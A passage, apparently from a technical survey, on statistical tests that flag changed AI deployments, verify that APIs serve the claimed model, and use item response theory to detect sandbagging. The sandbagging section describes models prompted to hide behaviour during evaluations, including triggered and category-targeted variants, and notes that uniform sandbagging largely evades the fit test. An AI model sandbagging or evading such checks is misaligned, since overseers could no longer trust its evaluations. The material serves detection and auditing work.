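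A permutation test also requires blocks to have the same size and internal correlations before a tester may swap them. If the true refusal rate is 10%, a rate measured over 20 sessions has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points from chance alone, compared with 0.7 points over 2,000 sessions. A small deployment would therefore look extreme more often than a large one.

Lee and colleagues' definition of hierarchical exchangeability allows blocks of different sizes, but it treats the size as a random feature of each subject. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the sizes must therefore be exchangeable too. The condition would fail if the company had deliberately picked a new deployment with 20 sessions as the suspect, to compare with 39 old ones that each have thousands. A simple remedy is to draw the same number of observations at random from every subject,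 as many as the smallest one has, as Dunn and colleagues do in one of their methods.

Sometimes the dependence comes from the prompts. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied surveys in which language models simulate consumers. Because the models are sensitive to wording, surveyors present each message in several paraphrases. Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of one message about buying sneakers into two sets, so there was no real difference to find. Two standard tests that treat the simulated consumers as independent should have reported a difference 5% of the time, but in some settings they did so more than 80% of the time. The rate grew with the number of paraphrases and the number of times each consumer answered.

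The standard tests failed because one paraphrase can shift many simulated consumers' answers in the same direction. Helm and Priebe instead average the answers to each paraphrase over all consumers, then randomly swap the two messages' labels for each paraphrase as a whole. The false-alarm rate of their test stayed close to 5%, or below it when there were few paraphrases. The company would face the same problem as the standard tests if it sent the suspect deployment differently worded test prompts from the others. Sending the same prompts to all 40 deployments avoids this, since a prompt that provokes refusals then affects every deployment in the same way.

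A related question is whether a single session from a new deployment is normal. Lee and colleagues' hierarchical conformal prediction tests this by ranking the session's score among the scores of reference sessions. Every reference deployment gets the same total weight, divided equally among its sessions, so a deployment with 5,000 sessions counts no more than one with 50. With K calibration deployments and no tied scores between deployments, the false-alarm rate is between α − 2/(K + 1) and α, regardless of the number of sessions.

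Dunn and colleagues offer a cruder method, which draws one session from each deployment, discards the rest and applies the ordinary conformal procedure. The result depends on which sessions it draws. Averaging the p-values over many draws makes the result more stable but raises the guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate from α to 2α, although the actual rate is usually close to α.

### Within a subject

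The within-subject design compares a deployment with its own past. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of its behaviour was the same in two periods. The tester measures the distance between the periods and pools the observations. The tester then shuffles them between the periods many times, recomputing the distance each time.

Suppose the suspect refused 10 requests in its first 100 sessions and 22 in the next 100. The distance between the two periods is 12 percentage points. Shuffling the 200 sessions produces a distance at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time, so p is about 0.03. If each period had contained 16 refusals, the distance would be 0 and p would be 1, but the overall refusal rate would still be 16% and the between-subjects p-value still 0.10.

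Conversely, the within-subject test can detect a change that the between-subjects test misses. Suppose a deployment refuses 5 requests in its first 100 sessions and 15 in the next 100. Its overall rate is 10%, the same as the reference average, so the between-subjects test shows nothing unusual, but the within-subject test again gives a p-value of about 0.03.

A within-subject test needs no reference deployments, because stable differences between deployments don't affect it. But it tests an exact null hypothesis, so with enough sessions it will detect changes too small to matter. The sessions must also be exchangeable across the two periods. If a few customers account for many sessions each, the tester should keep each customer's sessions together and shuffle customers instead of sessions. If more customers ask for refunds in the second period, refusals will rise even if the agent hasn't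 changed. Testers can avoid this by putting the same questions to the agent in both periods and shuffling the answers to each question separately, which is within-block shuffling with the question as the block.

### The Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space

Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a within-subject test that uses a fixed set of questions and needs only the agents' answers. It represents agents as points on a kind of map, called the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS). Drawing the map takes four steps:

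1. Put the same M questions to each of N agents in each of T periods, R times per question, and convert every answer into an embedding.
2. For each agent in each period, average the R embeddings for each question. This gives a table of numbers, X̄, with one row per question.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of tables by taking the differences between matching entries, squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. The pairs include the same agent in different periods, so the result is a matrix with NT rows and NT columns.
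4. Apply classical multidimensional scaling, which assigns each table a point in a space of few dimensions so that the distances between points match the matrix as closely as possible. The same technique can reconstruct a map of a country from a list of the distances between its cities.

An agent's score is the distance on the map between its points in two periods, ψ₁ and ψ₂, written ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖. To find the p-value, the tester pools the agent's answers to each question from both periods and randomly reassigns R of them to each period. The tester then recalculates the agent's distances to all the other points, places it on the map again and computes the new score. With B shuffles, the p-value is again (1 + count)/(B + 1).

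The tester keeps the axes of the map fixed during the shuffling. If they redrew the map after each shuffle, it might rotate or have a different number of dimensions, and the agent's score would change for reasons unrelated to its answers.

The other agents on the map stabilise its axes rather than serve as a reference set. More stable axes make the test more powerful. In one set of simulations, the test detected a fairly small change in 55% of cases with two agents on the map and in 90% with 100.

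#### False alarms

In the simulations, the test flagged between 5% and 10% of the agents whose behaviour hadn't changed, although the intended false-alarm rate was 5%. Bridgeford and Helm attribute the excess to the link between the shuffled answers and the map. A likely explanation is that the tester draws the map from the answers as actually divided between the two periods, so the map shows that division better than it shows the shuffled divisions, which weren't used to draw it.

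The newest version of the paper adds a variant that removes this link. It splits each agent's answers at random, draws the map with one half and runs the permutation test on the other. The table compares this variant with the original test in a simulation with 25 agents and ten questions. The false-alarm figures are ranges over two types of unchanged agent, and the power figures are for a change half the size of the largest one simulated.

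| Answers per question in each period | False alarms, original test | False alarms, split version | Power, original test | Power, split version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2–9.8% | 4.0–5.3% | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| 20 | 6.9–7.0% | 4.7–4.8% | 90.5% | 78.0% |
| 50 | 7.0–7.2% | 4.8–5.6% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

The split version has somewhat less power than the original test, especially with few answers, but part of the original's advantage comes from flagging too many agents in general. A tester who wants to interpret a p-value of 0.04 literally should use the split version.

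Changes confined to a few questions are harder to detect. When an average of one question in 20 was affected, the original test flagged 8.3% of the changed agents and 7.3% of the unchanged ones, so it barely distinguished them. Bridgeford and Helm then made the shift on the affected questions about 4.5 times as large, which kept the total change the same as if all 20 questions had shifted. Power was then 92%. An operator worried about a particular topic should therefore ask mostly about that topic. Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge that there is not yet a principled way to decide when a question set is broad enough.

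#### Simulated members of Congress

Bridgeford and Helm also applied the test to 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All the agents used the same language model, Ministral 8B. For each question, a search tool gave the model the two most relevant tweets that the politician had posted so far, and the model answered in the politician's voice. Because the language model stayed the same, changes in an agent's answers had to come from the growing collection of tweets.

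The agents answered each question 25 times at 14 points in time between 2018 and 2024. Bridgeford and Helm expected the COVID-19 pandemic to affect the answers to 100 questions on public health. Another 100 questions on general politics served as a control for ordinary political change, and 100 on sweets and chocolate served as a control for changes unrelated to politics, such as shifts in how politicians write or quirks of the software.

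For each set of questions, Bridgeford and Helm averaged the agents' movement on the map over each of the 13 intervals between measurements and ranked the intervals by that average. They used Kendall's tau to check whether the largest movements came closest to April 2021, the middle of the pandemic's first two years. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

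| Questions | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

For public health, the four intervals with the strongest evidence of change were the four in the pandemic's first two years. The result for sweets makes it unlikely that a general change in the tweets or the software explains this pattern. The contrast with general politics is less convincing, because the standard error of Kendall's tau with 13 intervals is about 0.21 if the rankings are unrelated. A gap of 0.17 between two tau values could therefore easily be chance. The study also can't measure the false-alarm rate for individual agents, since nobody knows which of the 99 should have changed.

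Bridgeford and Helm created a second test for groups of agents, such as all the Republicans. It compares the group's points in one period with its points in another, but doesn't identify which agents moved. Each shuffle independently gives every agent a 50% chance of having its two points swapped. The test is much faster than the one for individual agents because the distances between points don't need recalculating. Its false alarm rate stayed near 5% in most of the simulations. In the congressional data, its p-values tended to rank the intervals in a similar order to the combined p-values of the individual tests, with a Kendall's tau of 0.69 for Republicans and 0.43 for Democrats.

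Bridgeford and Helm found nearly the same pattern of group-level changes with each of four embedding models, with rank correlations above 0.99. The pattern varied somewhat more with the number of tweets the search tool supplied (one, two or three), with correlations between 0.81 and 0.87.

#### Change is not the same as abnormality

The TDKPS test for individual agents detects whether an agent has changed, not whether it differs from a population. If someone gave a deployment the wrong instructions on its first day and nobody altered them, its answers would keep the same distribution and the test would have no change to detect. The test may well flag a healthy deployment after a routine update. A flag also does not show whether the language model, the tools, the stored data or the surroundings caused the change.

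Agents with memory are a further problem, because their answers are supposed to change as they learn about their users. Bridgeford and Helm suggest first observing how quickly such an agent normally changes, much as factories use control charts to monitor production.

The company could use the same kind of map for a between-subjects test, although Bridgeford and Helm did not try this. It would ask all 40 deployments the same questions in a single period and draw the map from all their answers. Each deployment's score would be its distance from the average position of the other 39. The procedure treats all the deployments alike, so if the suspect is exchangeable with the others, the rank of its score gives a valid p-value.

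## How can one tell whether an API still serves the model it claims to serve?

The reference for an API endpoint is usually one trusted model rather than a population of deployments. The provider says which model it serves, but customers can't inspect it. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that they normally see only the response and metadata that the provider controls. A provider can cut costs by serving a smaller model, or by quantising the right one, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers. It may also fine-tune the model, add hidden instructions or misconfigure the software.

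If the model's weights are public, the tester can run a genuine copy as the reference. For a closed model sold through a reseller, the tester can use the developer's own API instead. The tester can also compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones, which shows whether the endpoint has changed but not whether it served the genuine model at the start.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

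Gao and colleagues use a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference model and the API, with the same settings, and tests whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Comparing the frequency of every possible answer is impractical, because a model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 128,256⁵⁰ possible answers of 50 tokens. The tester therefore needs a measure of distance between the two distributions that can be estimated from a few hundred answers.

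Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two answers. If P is the reference's distribution of answers and Q the endpoint's, then

MMD = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 · S(P, Q)

where S(P, P) is the average similarity of two independent reference answers, S(Q, Q) is the same for two endpoint answers, and S(P, Q) is the average similarity of one answer from each. (Many papers call this quantity the squared MMD.) If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. To estimate it, the tester averages over the pairs in the two samples, without pairing any answer with itself.

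Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit", and the kernel is 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. The reference returns "apple" four times and "pear" once, while the endpoint returns "pear" five times. Six of the ten pairs of reference answers match, so S(P, P) is 0.6. All the pairs of endpoint answers match, so S(Q, Q) is 1. Five of the 25 pairs with one answer from each source match, so S(P, Q) is 0.2. The estimated MMD is 0.6 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2.

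A permutation test shows whether 1.2 is large. There are 252 ways to divide the ten answers into two groups of five, and the estimate depends only on how the four apples fall:

| Apples in each group | Number of divisions | Estimated MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 3 and 1 | 120 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 2 | 120 | −0.24 |

The p-value is 12/252, or 0.048, so a test with α = 5% would narrowly flag the endpoint. The estimate can be negative, although the true MMD can't. With several prompts, the tester compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the MMD over prompts.

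Exact matching works badly for long answers because a small sample may contain no two identical answers, and then every average is zero. One solution is to keep the answers short. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) verifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers to an everyday question. Gao and colleagues instead use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

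The Hamming kernel detects partial overlap but misses some differences. Suppose one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another does the same with "red bus" and "blue car". Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the Hamming MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

### Model Equality Testing and its audit

In simulations in which models continued Wikipedia passages, the Hamming kernel needed fewer samples than the four alternatives Gao and colleagues tried. The median power of 77.4% mentioned earlier came from 25 prompts, or 250 answers. The test also had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code, which has little to do with continuing Wikipedia articles. Swapping one model for another was easier to detect, with 100% power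 except between members of the Llama family. Power was 75% for Llama-3.1 8B against Llama-3.1 70B.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

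Some of the differences were large. The MMD between Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B and the genuine model was 0.03, about the same as between the genuine model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the genuine model's, which could be due to a different sampling setting rather than a different model. A large MMD also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On coding problems, the MMD between two providers accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

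### Tests that use other evidence

Later methods compare something other than overlapping text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* uses the probabilities that the reference model gives to the endpoint's words. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use a random seed shared with the provider, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, use the endpoint's choice of tools. The methods need different access and different amounts of data:

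| Test | What the tester needs | Typical amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming MMD | Text from both systems | 250 answers from each |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text from the endpoint, token probabilities from the reference | 100 answers from the endpoint, 10,000 from the reference |
| DiFR with a shared seed | The model's weights, the provider's sampling method and the seed | 300 to 10,000 tokens from the endpoint |
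| AgentProv | Tool choices from both systems | 1,000 requests to each |

#### The rank-based uniformity test

This test sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. For every token in the answer, the tester looks up how highly the reference model ranked it among the possible next tokens, then averages the logarithms of these ranks. An answer containing only the reference model's top-ranked tokens scores 0, and lower-ranked tokens raise the score. The tester then ranks this score among the scores of 100 reference answers to the same prompt, breaking ties at random.

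If the endpoint serves the genuine model, its position is equally likely to be anywhere from lowest to highest, for the same reason that a conformal p-value is uniformly distributed. The positions over 100 prompts should therefore be spread evenly, and the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of fit, measures how far they depart from an even spread. The prompts are ordinary user questions and none is repeated, so a dishonest provider is less likely to recognise the audit and answer it with the genuine model.

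The researchers simulated providers that diverted some of their requests to an altered model. They measured each test's power, the probability that it detects the change, and averaged it over diverted shares from 0 to 100%. At the 5% level, a test that couldn't detect the change at all would average 0.05. Against 4-bit versions of three models, the rank-based test averaged 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD test. Hidden prompts meant to disable a model's safety training were easy to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, so an API that passes could still be serving a model quantised in this way.

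#### DiFR

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. A common sampling method adds random noise to every logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise depends only on a seed, so a tester who knows the seed can run the endpoint's answer through a trusted copy of the model and see which token the endpoint should have picked at each step. The anomaly score is the total for that token minus the total for the token the endpoint picked.

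For example, the trusted copy's totals might be 5.2 for "cat" and 5.1 for "dog". If the endpoint picked "dog", the score would be 0.1, which a rounding error could explain. If the total for "dog" were 2.0 instead, the score would be 3.2, which rounding probably wouldn't explain. The tester caps extreme values and averages the scores over many tokens.

More than 98% of tokens match between honest systems, so even small departures are noticeable. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUROC of 0.999. Detection was harder when only the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8-bit precision. An AUROC above 0.99 then required about 3,000 tokens, and reliable detection with a false-alarm rate below 1% required closer to 10,000.

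Few providers are likely to share seeds and details of their sampling software with every customer. The tester doesn't need a seed at temperature zero, which removes the random noise, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only for requests at that setting. They also offer a version of the test that compares compressed activations. It detects 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, but the provider must record and send the activations.

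#### AgentProv

AgentProv offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as four calendar functions with different names, and records which one it calls. The model has few options, so the exact-match kernel works well. Wang and colleagues used 20 such tasks, with 50 requests for each, and shuffled the answers between the two systems being compared within each task. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and never flagged a model when comparing it with itself. With ten requests per task, it still distinguished 94% of the pairs.

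The reason for using tools is that providers often add text to a customer's prompt. Wang and colleagues checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and found that 44% reported a prompt length that didn't match the model's official format. They then added each of three system messages (instructions the customer doesn't normally see) to five models without changing the weights. The MMD test flagged 10 of the 15 combinations, the rank-based test 8 and AgentProv 1. A single space as the message was enough for the MMD test to flag three of the five models. These rates are rough because so few models were tested, and AgentProv flagged two of six models in another experiment that added instructions from an agent framework.

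Whether these flags are false alarms depends on the null hypothesis. They are false alarms if the customer wants to know whether the provider serves the right weights. If the customer wants the same behaviour as the reference, a hidden prompt that changes the answers is a real difference. The paper that introduced the rank-based test counts detecting hidden prompts as a success.

AgentProv's tolerance also makes it miss some model changes. It passed a 4-bit version of a Qwen model that both other tests flagged, although it did flag a 4-bit Llama. It also missed a simulated provider that answered half of the requests for GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Of nine live endpoints, AgentProv flagged two, the rank-based test seven and the MMD test eight, but nobody outside the providers knows which of these verdicts are right.

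### Harmless differences

Two identical copies of a model can give different answers because computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order of additions inside a language model depends on the processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A rounding error occasionally changes which token scores highest, and the model then continues the answer from a different token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero, on the same software, produced 80 different answers.

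The software that runs a model can affect its answers much more than rounding alone would suggest. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models at temperature zero on the same processor with five such programs, called inference engines, and compared them with a reference implementation. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. The lowest-scoring engine, Ollama, gave a different answer from the reference on 27% of the problems. The 16.6-point range in accuracy was the largest in the main experiments, although a repeat on another type of processor produced a range of 17.2 points. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the range on the same problems was only 0.4 points.

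Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to numerical drift and partly to default settings that an operator could correct. A gap of 16.6 points matters to a customer even if the provider serves exactly the promised weights. The choice of engine also changed how often one model complied with adversarial prompts, by up to 8.9 points.

Such variation makes the null hypothesis of exact equality false for many honest endpoints. The study of the rank-based test compared three models on one type of processor with the same models on another. Both tests were meant to flag 5% of trials, but the MMD test flagged 8.4% to 14.2% and the rank-based test flagged 5.8% to 9.4%. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so chance alone would rarely move it by more than 2 points. In another case, Hugging Face's endpoint for a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character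 by one position, so the Hamming MMD test flagged all the trials. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged 21% of trials.

These rates would be higher with more data. Suppose a software change raises the share of "yes" answers to a question from 50% to 51%. With 250 answers from each system, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level would flag the difference about 6% of the time. With 10,000 answers from each, the figure would be 29%, and with 100,000, more than 99%. Small audits often pass honest endpoints only because they have too little power to detect such small differences.

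### Setting a tolerance

Auditors already allow for small differences informally. Gao and colleagues repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the tests rejected it. The study of the rank-based test counted only rejection rates above 50% as a significant deviation, so the change of processor passed. But this allowance depends on the sample size, so the same endpoint could pass with 100 answers per test and fail with 10,000.

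A limit on the distance itself avoids this problem. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of inference services, compares the token probabilities of an endpoint with those of the developer's own API on 1,024 prompts and converts the difference into a fidelity score. It labels an endpoint "faithful" at 99.5 or above, "quantised or modified" below 95, and "drifted" in between. It penalises only undisclosed differences, so a provider that openly sells an 8-bit version is not penalised for it. The limits would have to be calibrated on honest endpoints to give them a false-alarm rate.

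Karvonen and colleagues suggest setting the limit by deliberately changing the trusted model, such as by using an 8-bit working memory or raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The tester measures how far this change moves the score and flags only endpoints whose scores move further. This gives the limit a concrete meaning, but the tester will also ignore any fault that moves the score no further than the deliberate change did.

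A November 2025 comparison of this kind covered five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score fell between those of the full 16-bit model and the version with an 8-bit working memory, consistent with what it advertised. SiliconFlow's score was close to that of an 8-bit model, which it claimed to serve. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their divergence. A test for an exact match would probably have rejected all five with that much data, without distinguishing Groq from the rest.

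### Using several legitimate implementations

The tester can list the implementations that count as legitimate instead of choosing a tolerance. In their commercial audit, Gao and colleagues accepted weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, tested each endpoint against both versions, and flagged it only if both tests rejected. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. If the endpoint serves the 32-bit version, for instance, the test against that version rejects with probability at most α, so both tests reject with probability at most α. This also lowers the test's power, because an altered model goes undetected if it resembles either version.

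A legitimate pair can also serve as a negative control, a comparison in which a good test should find no difference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a simple text classifier to the answers that Gao and colleagues had released. The classifier could not tell the answers of 32-bit models from those of 16-bit models, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.53 for two sizes of Llama-3. It separated 8-bit answers almost perfectly for the 70-billion-parameter model (0.99) but not for the 8-billion-parameter one (0.45). The control makes the result for the larger model more convincing, because the classifier wasn't reacting to every change of precision.

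Karvonen and colleagues pooled the scores of several honest set-ups with different processors and different ways of dividing the work between them. Pooling hardly affected detection for two smaller models. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it widened the range of normal scores so much that a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 went undetected even with 10,000 tokens. When the tester used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the rise.

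It can be difficult to decide what belongs in the pool. Running that Qwen model with Hugging Face's software gave an average score of 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 for a 4-bit version on the usual engine. Both averages leave out the few tokens that the sampling rules would have excluded. Karvonen and colleagues removed these Hugging Face runs from their main pool because including them would have made serious faults look normal. Pape and colleagues, however, chose Hugging Face's software as their reference. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the user has to decide which differences are acceptable.

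The false-alarm rate from such a pool applies only to the set-ups in it. If a threshold flags 1% of token batches from four honest set-ups, a tester still knows little about how often it would flag a fifth, because the tokens are repeated observations of the same four set-ups. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and services, so an honest endpoint could easily run on one outside the pool. To reach a p-value of 0.05 by ranking a new endpoint among honest ones, a tester would need at least 19 honest implementations, however many tokens each one supplied.

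## Can other models serve as the reference for one model?

A newly released model has no genuine copy to compare it with, but a tester can compare it with other models. Models get different scores on the same benchmark, so a high or low score is not strange in itself. The pattern of right and wrong answers can be more informative. For example, a model that solves the hardest equations on a mathematics benchmark but fails simple additions is worth investigating, even if another model gets the same score.

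### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) separates a test-taker's ability from the pattern of their answers. It uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question, or item. Examiners use it for large tests such as the Graduate Record Examination. When researchers apply it to AI, the test-takers are models and the items are benchmark questions.

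*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a version called the two-parameter logistic model (2PL), which goes back to work by Lord in 1952 and Birnbaum in 1968. The probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model two units above passes 88% of the time. If a is 3, one unit is enough for 95%, so an item with high discrimination separates models just above its difficulty sharply from those just below. The units are called logits.

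The 2PL also assumes local independence, which means that for a model of known ability, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. The probability of a whole set of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the individual answers.

### The person-fit statistic

A person-fit statistic measures how well one test-taker's answers match what the IRT model predicts at that test-taker's ability. One of the most popular is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced in 1985. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the model passes item i and 0 if it fails. The logarithm of the probability of its answers is

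l = Σ [Xᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − Xᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)]

At the model's ability, l has the following expected value and variance:

E(l) = Σ [Pᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − Pᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)]

Var(l) = Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) · [log(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ))]²

The statistic is the difference between the actual and expected values, in standard deviations:

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

A strongly negative l_z means that the answers are improbable for a model of that ability.

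Suppose a test has four items, all with a discrimination of 1 and with difficulties symmetrical around zero. Models A and B each pass two of them, so both have an estimated ability of 0.

| Difficulty | Probability of passing at ability 0 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | Pass | Fail |
| −1 | 0.73 | Pass | Fail |
| 1 | 0.27 | Fail | Pass |
| 2 | 0.12 | Fail | Pass |

The two models have the same score, and for both, E(l) is −1.90 and the standard deviation is 1.11. Model A's answers have l = −0.88, so its l_z is (−0.88 + 1.90)/1.11, or about 0.9. Model B's answers have l = −6.88, which gives an l_z of about −4.5, so only B's answers are strange.

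The true probability of B's answers at ability 0 is 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.12, or about one in a thousand. A table of the normal distribution gives about four in a million for −4.5, so using it here would be a mistake. According to Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly, the normal distribution is wrong for such statistics because the number of items is finite and because the tester has to estimate the ability.

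### Looking for sandbagging

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging, in which a model hides its ordinary behaviour during an evaluation. They gave 192 language models eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, asking each item once. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless requests that look harmful, and tell the truth. "Ability" here means a tendency to give the answer the benchmark rewards. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a model passes an item by refusing, so an easy item is one that nearly every model refuses.

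The researchers fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Higher scores on some benchmarks even go with lower scores on others, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Pooling the benchmarks would have made l_z misleading, since an ordinary model that reliably refuses harmful requests but often gives false answers would seem to fail easy items and pass hard ones.

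The sandbagging experiments used 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A system message told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request (uniform sandbagging), only to the category of harm where the model was weakest (targeted), or only to requests containing a trigger phrase (triggered). Each version came in three wordings: a plain instruction, a persona and an incentive.

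The test flagged a run if l_z was −0.87 or lower. That cutoff was the 10th percentile among 171 models answering the same items without the instruction, so the test flags 10% of those models.

| Sandbagging | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

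Targeted sandbagging makes a permissive model refuse everything in one category, including requests that only the strictest models normally refuse. In other categories, the model still complies with requests that most models refuse. Its estimated ability falls in between and fits neither set of answers well, so l_z is low.

Uniform sandbagging raises the refusal rate everywhere, just as a stricter model would. The estimated ability rises, and the answers look normal for that higher ability. More items don't solve this problem. With the plain wording, the test flagged one of 11 uniform runs using 100 items and two of 11 using all 196. It flagged a higher share of runs with the incentive wording, possibly because that wording changed the models' answers less evenly.

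These rates are imprecise because each is based on only 30 or 31 runs. The difference between 90% and 97% is three missed runs versus one. The gap between selective and uniform sandbagging is much too large to be explained by the small number of runs.

#### Ability shift

The second test compares the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model. It uses 40 items and flags the run if the change is larger than the smallest gap 40 items can reliably detect. Uniform sandbagging raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits, enough to increase the chance of refusing from 50% to 84% on an item with a discrimination of 1. Targeted and triggered sandbagging raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits.

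The ability test flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including all those with the plain and persona wordings that l_z had missed. A combined test, which flags a run if either test does, caught 94% to 97% of each kind of sandbagging. But it also flags every normal model that either test flags, so its false-alarm rate is at least 10%, the rate for l_z alone.

The ability test doesn't help with a model that has sandbagged uniformly since its first evaluation, because the earlier estimate would be just as misleading. In that case the tester has only l_z, which missed about two-thirds of the uniform runs.

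#### Response fingerprints

Two models can have the same ability and still answer many items differently. A 40-item ability test could tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs of 134 models on at least one benchmark. The 41 pairs it could not tell apart still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across all the benchmarks, and every one of the 8,911 pairs disagreed on at least 284.

The third test therefore compares a model's answers with stored answers to the same items. Like the endpoint tests, it uses one particular model as its reference. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried 16 endpoints again on 500 items each, and the test correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. It also did not separate two catalogue entries whose answers differed from each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items. When each entry was queried again, its new answers differed from its own stored answers on more items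 than that.

The test requires measuring how often an unchanged endpoint's answers differ across repeated queries, and this rate depends heavily on how the answers are scored. The median rate was 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness whose scoring is sensitive to small changes in wording. One endpoint's TruthfulQA answers differed from its answers two months earlier on 33.6% of items. Repeated querying of that endpoint would explain only 2.0%, so its behaviour had almost certainly changed.

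#### Prompted and trained sandbagging

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they prompted models to sandbag but did not train them to. A model told to be cautious in one category does nothing to keep its pattern of answers plausible. A model trained to hide its behaviour could learn to raise its refusal rate evenly, or to give the answers typical of a stricter model. The experiments therefore show that l_z can detect uneven caution, but give little idea of how often it would catch a model trained to avoid detection.

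### Estimating ability from the same answers

The tester calculates l_z using an ability estimated from the same answers that are being tested. The estimate shifts towards the ability that makes those answers most probable, so they look less surprising than they would at the model's true ability. Normal models' l_z values therefore vary less than values from a standard normal distribution, and a threshold taken from that distribution flags fewer of them than intended.

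Snijders derived a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives a simpler derivation. If wᵢ stands for log(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)), the uncorrected variance is Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). For a long test, the correct variance is approximately

Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) − (Σ Pᵢ′wᵢ)² / I(θ)

Here Pᵢ′ is the slope of the item's curve at the model's ability. I(θ) is the Fisher information, Σ (Pᵢ′)² / [Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)], which measures how precisely the items determine ability. The subtracted term can't be negative, so the correction never increases the variance.

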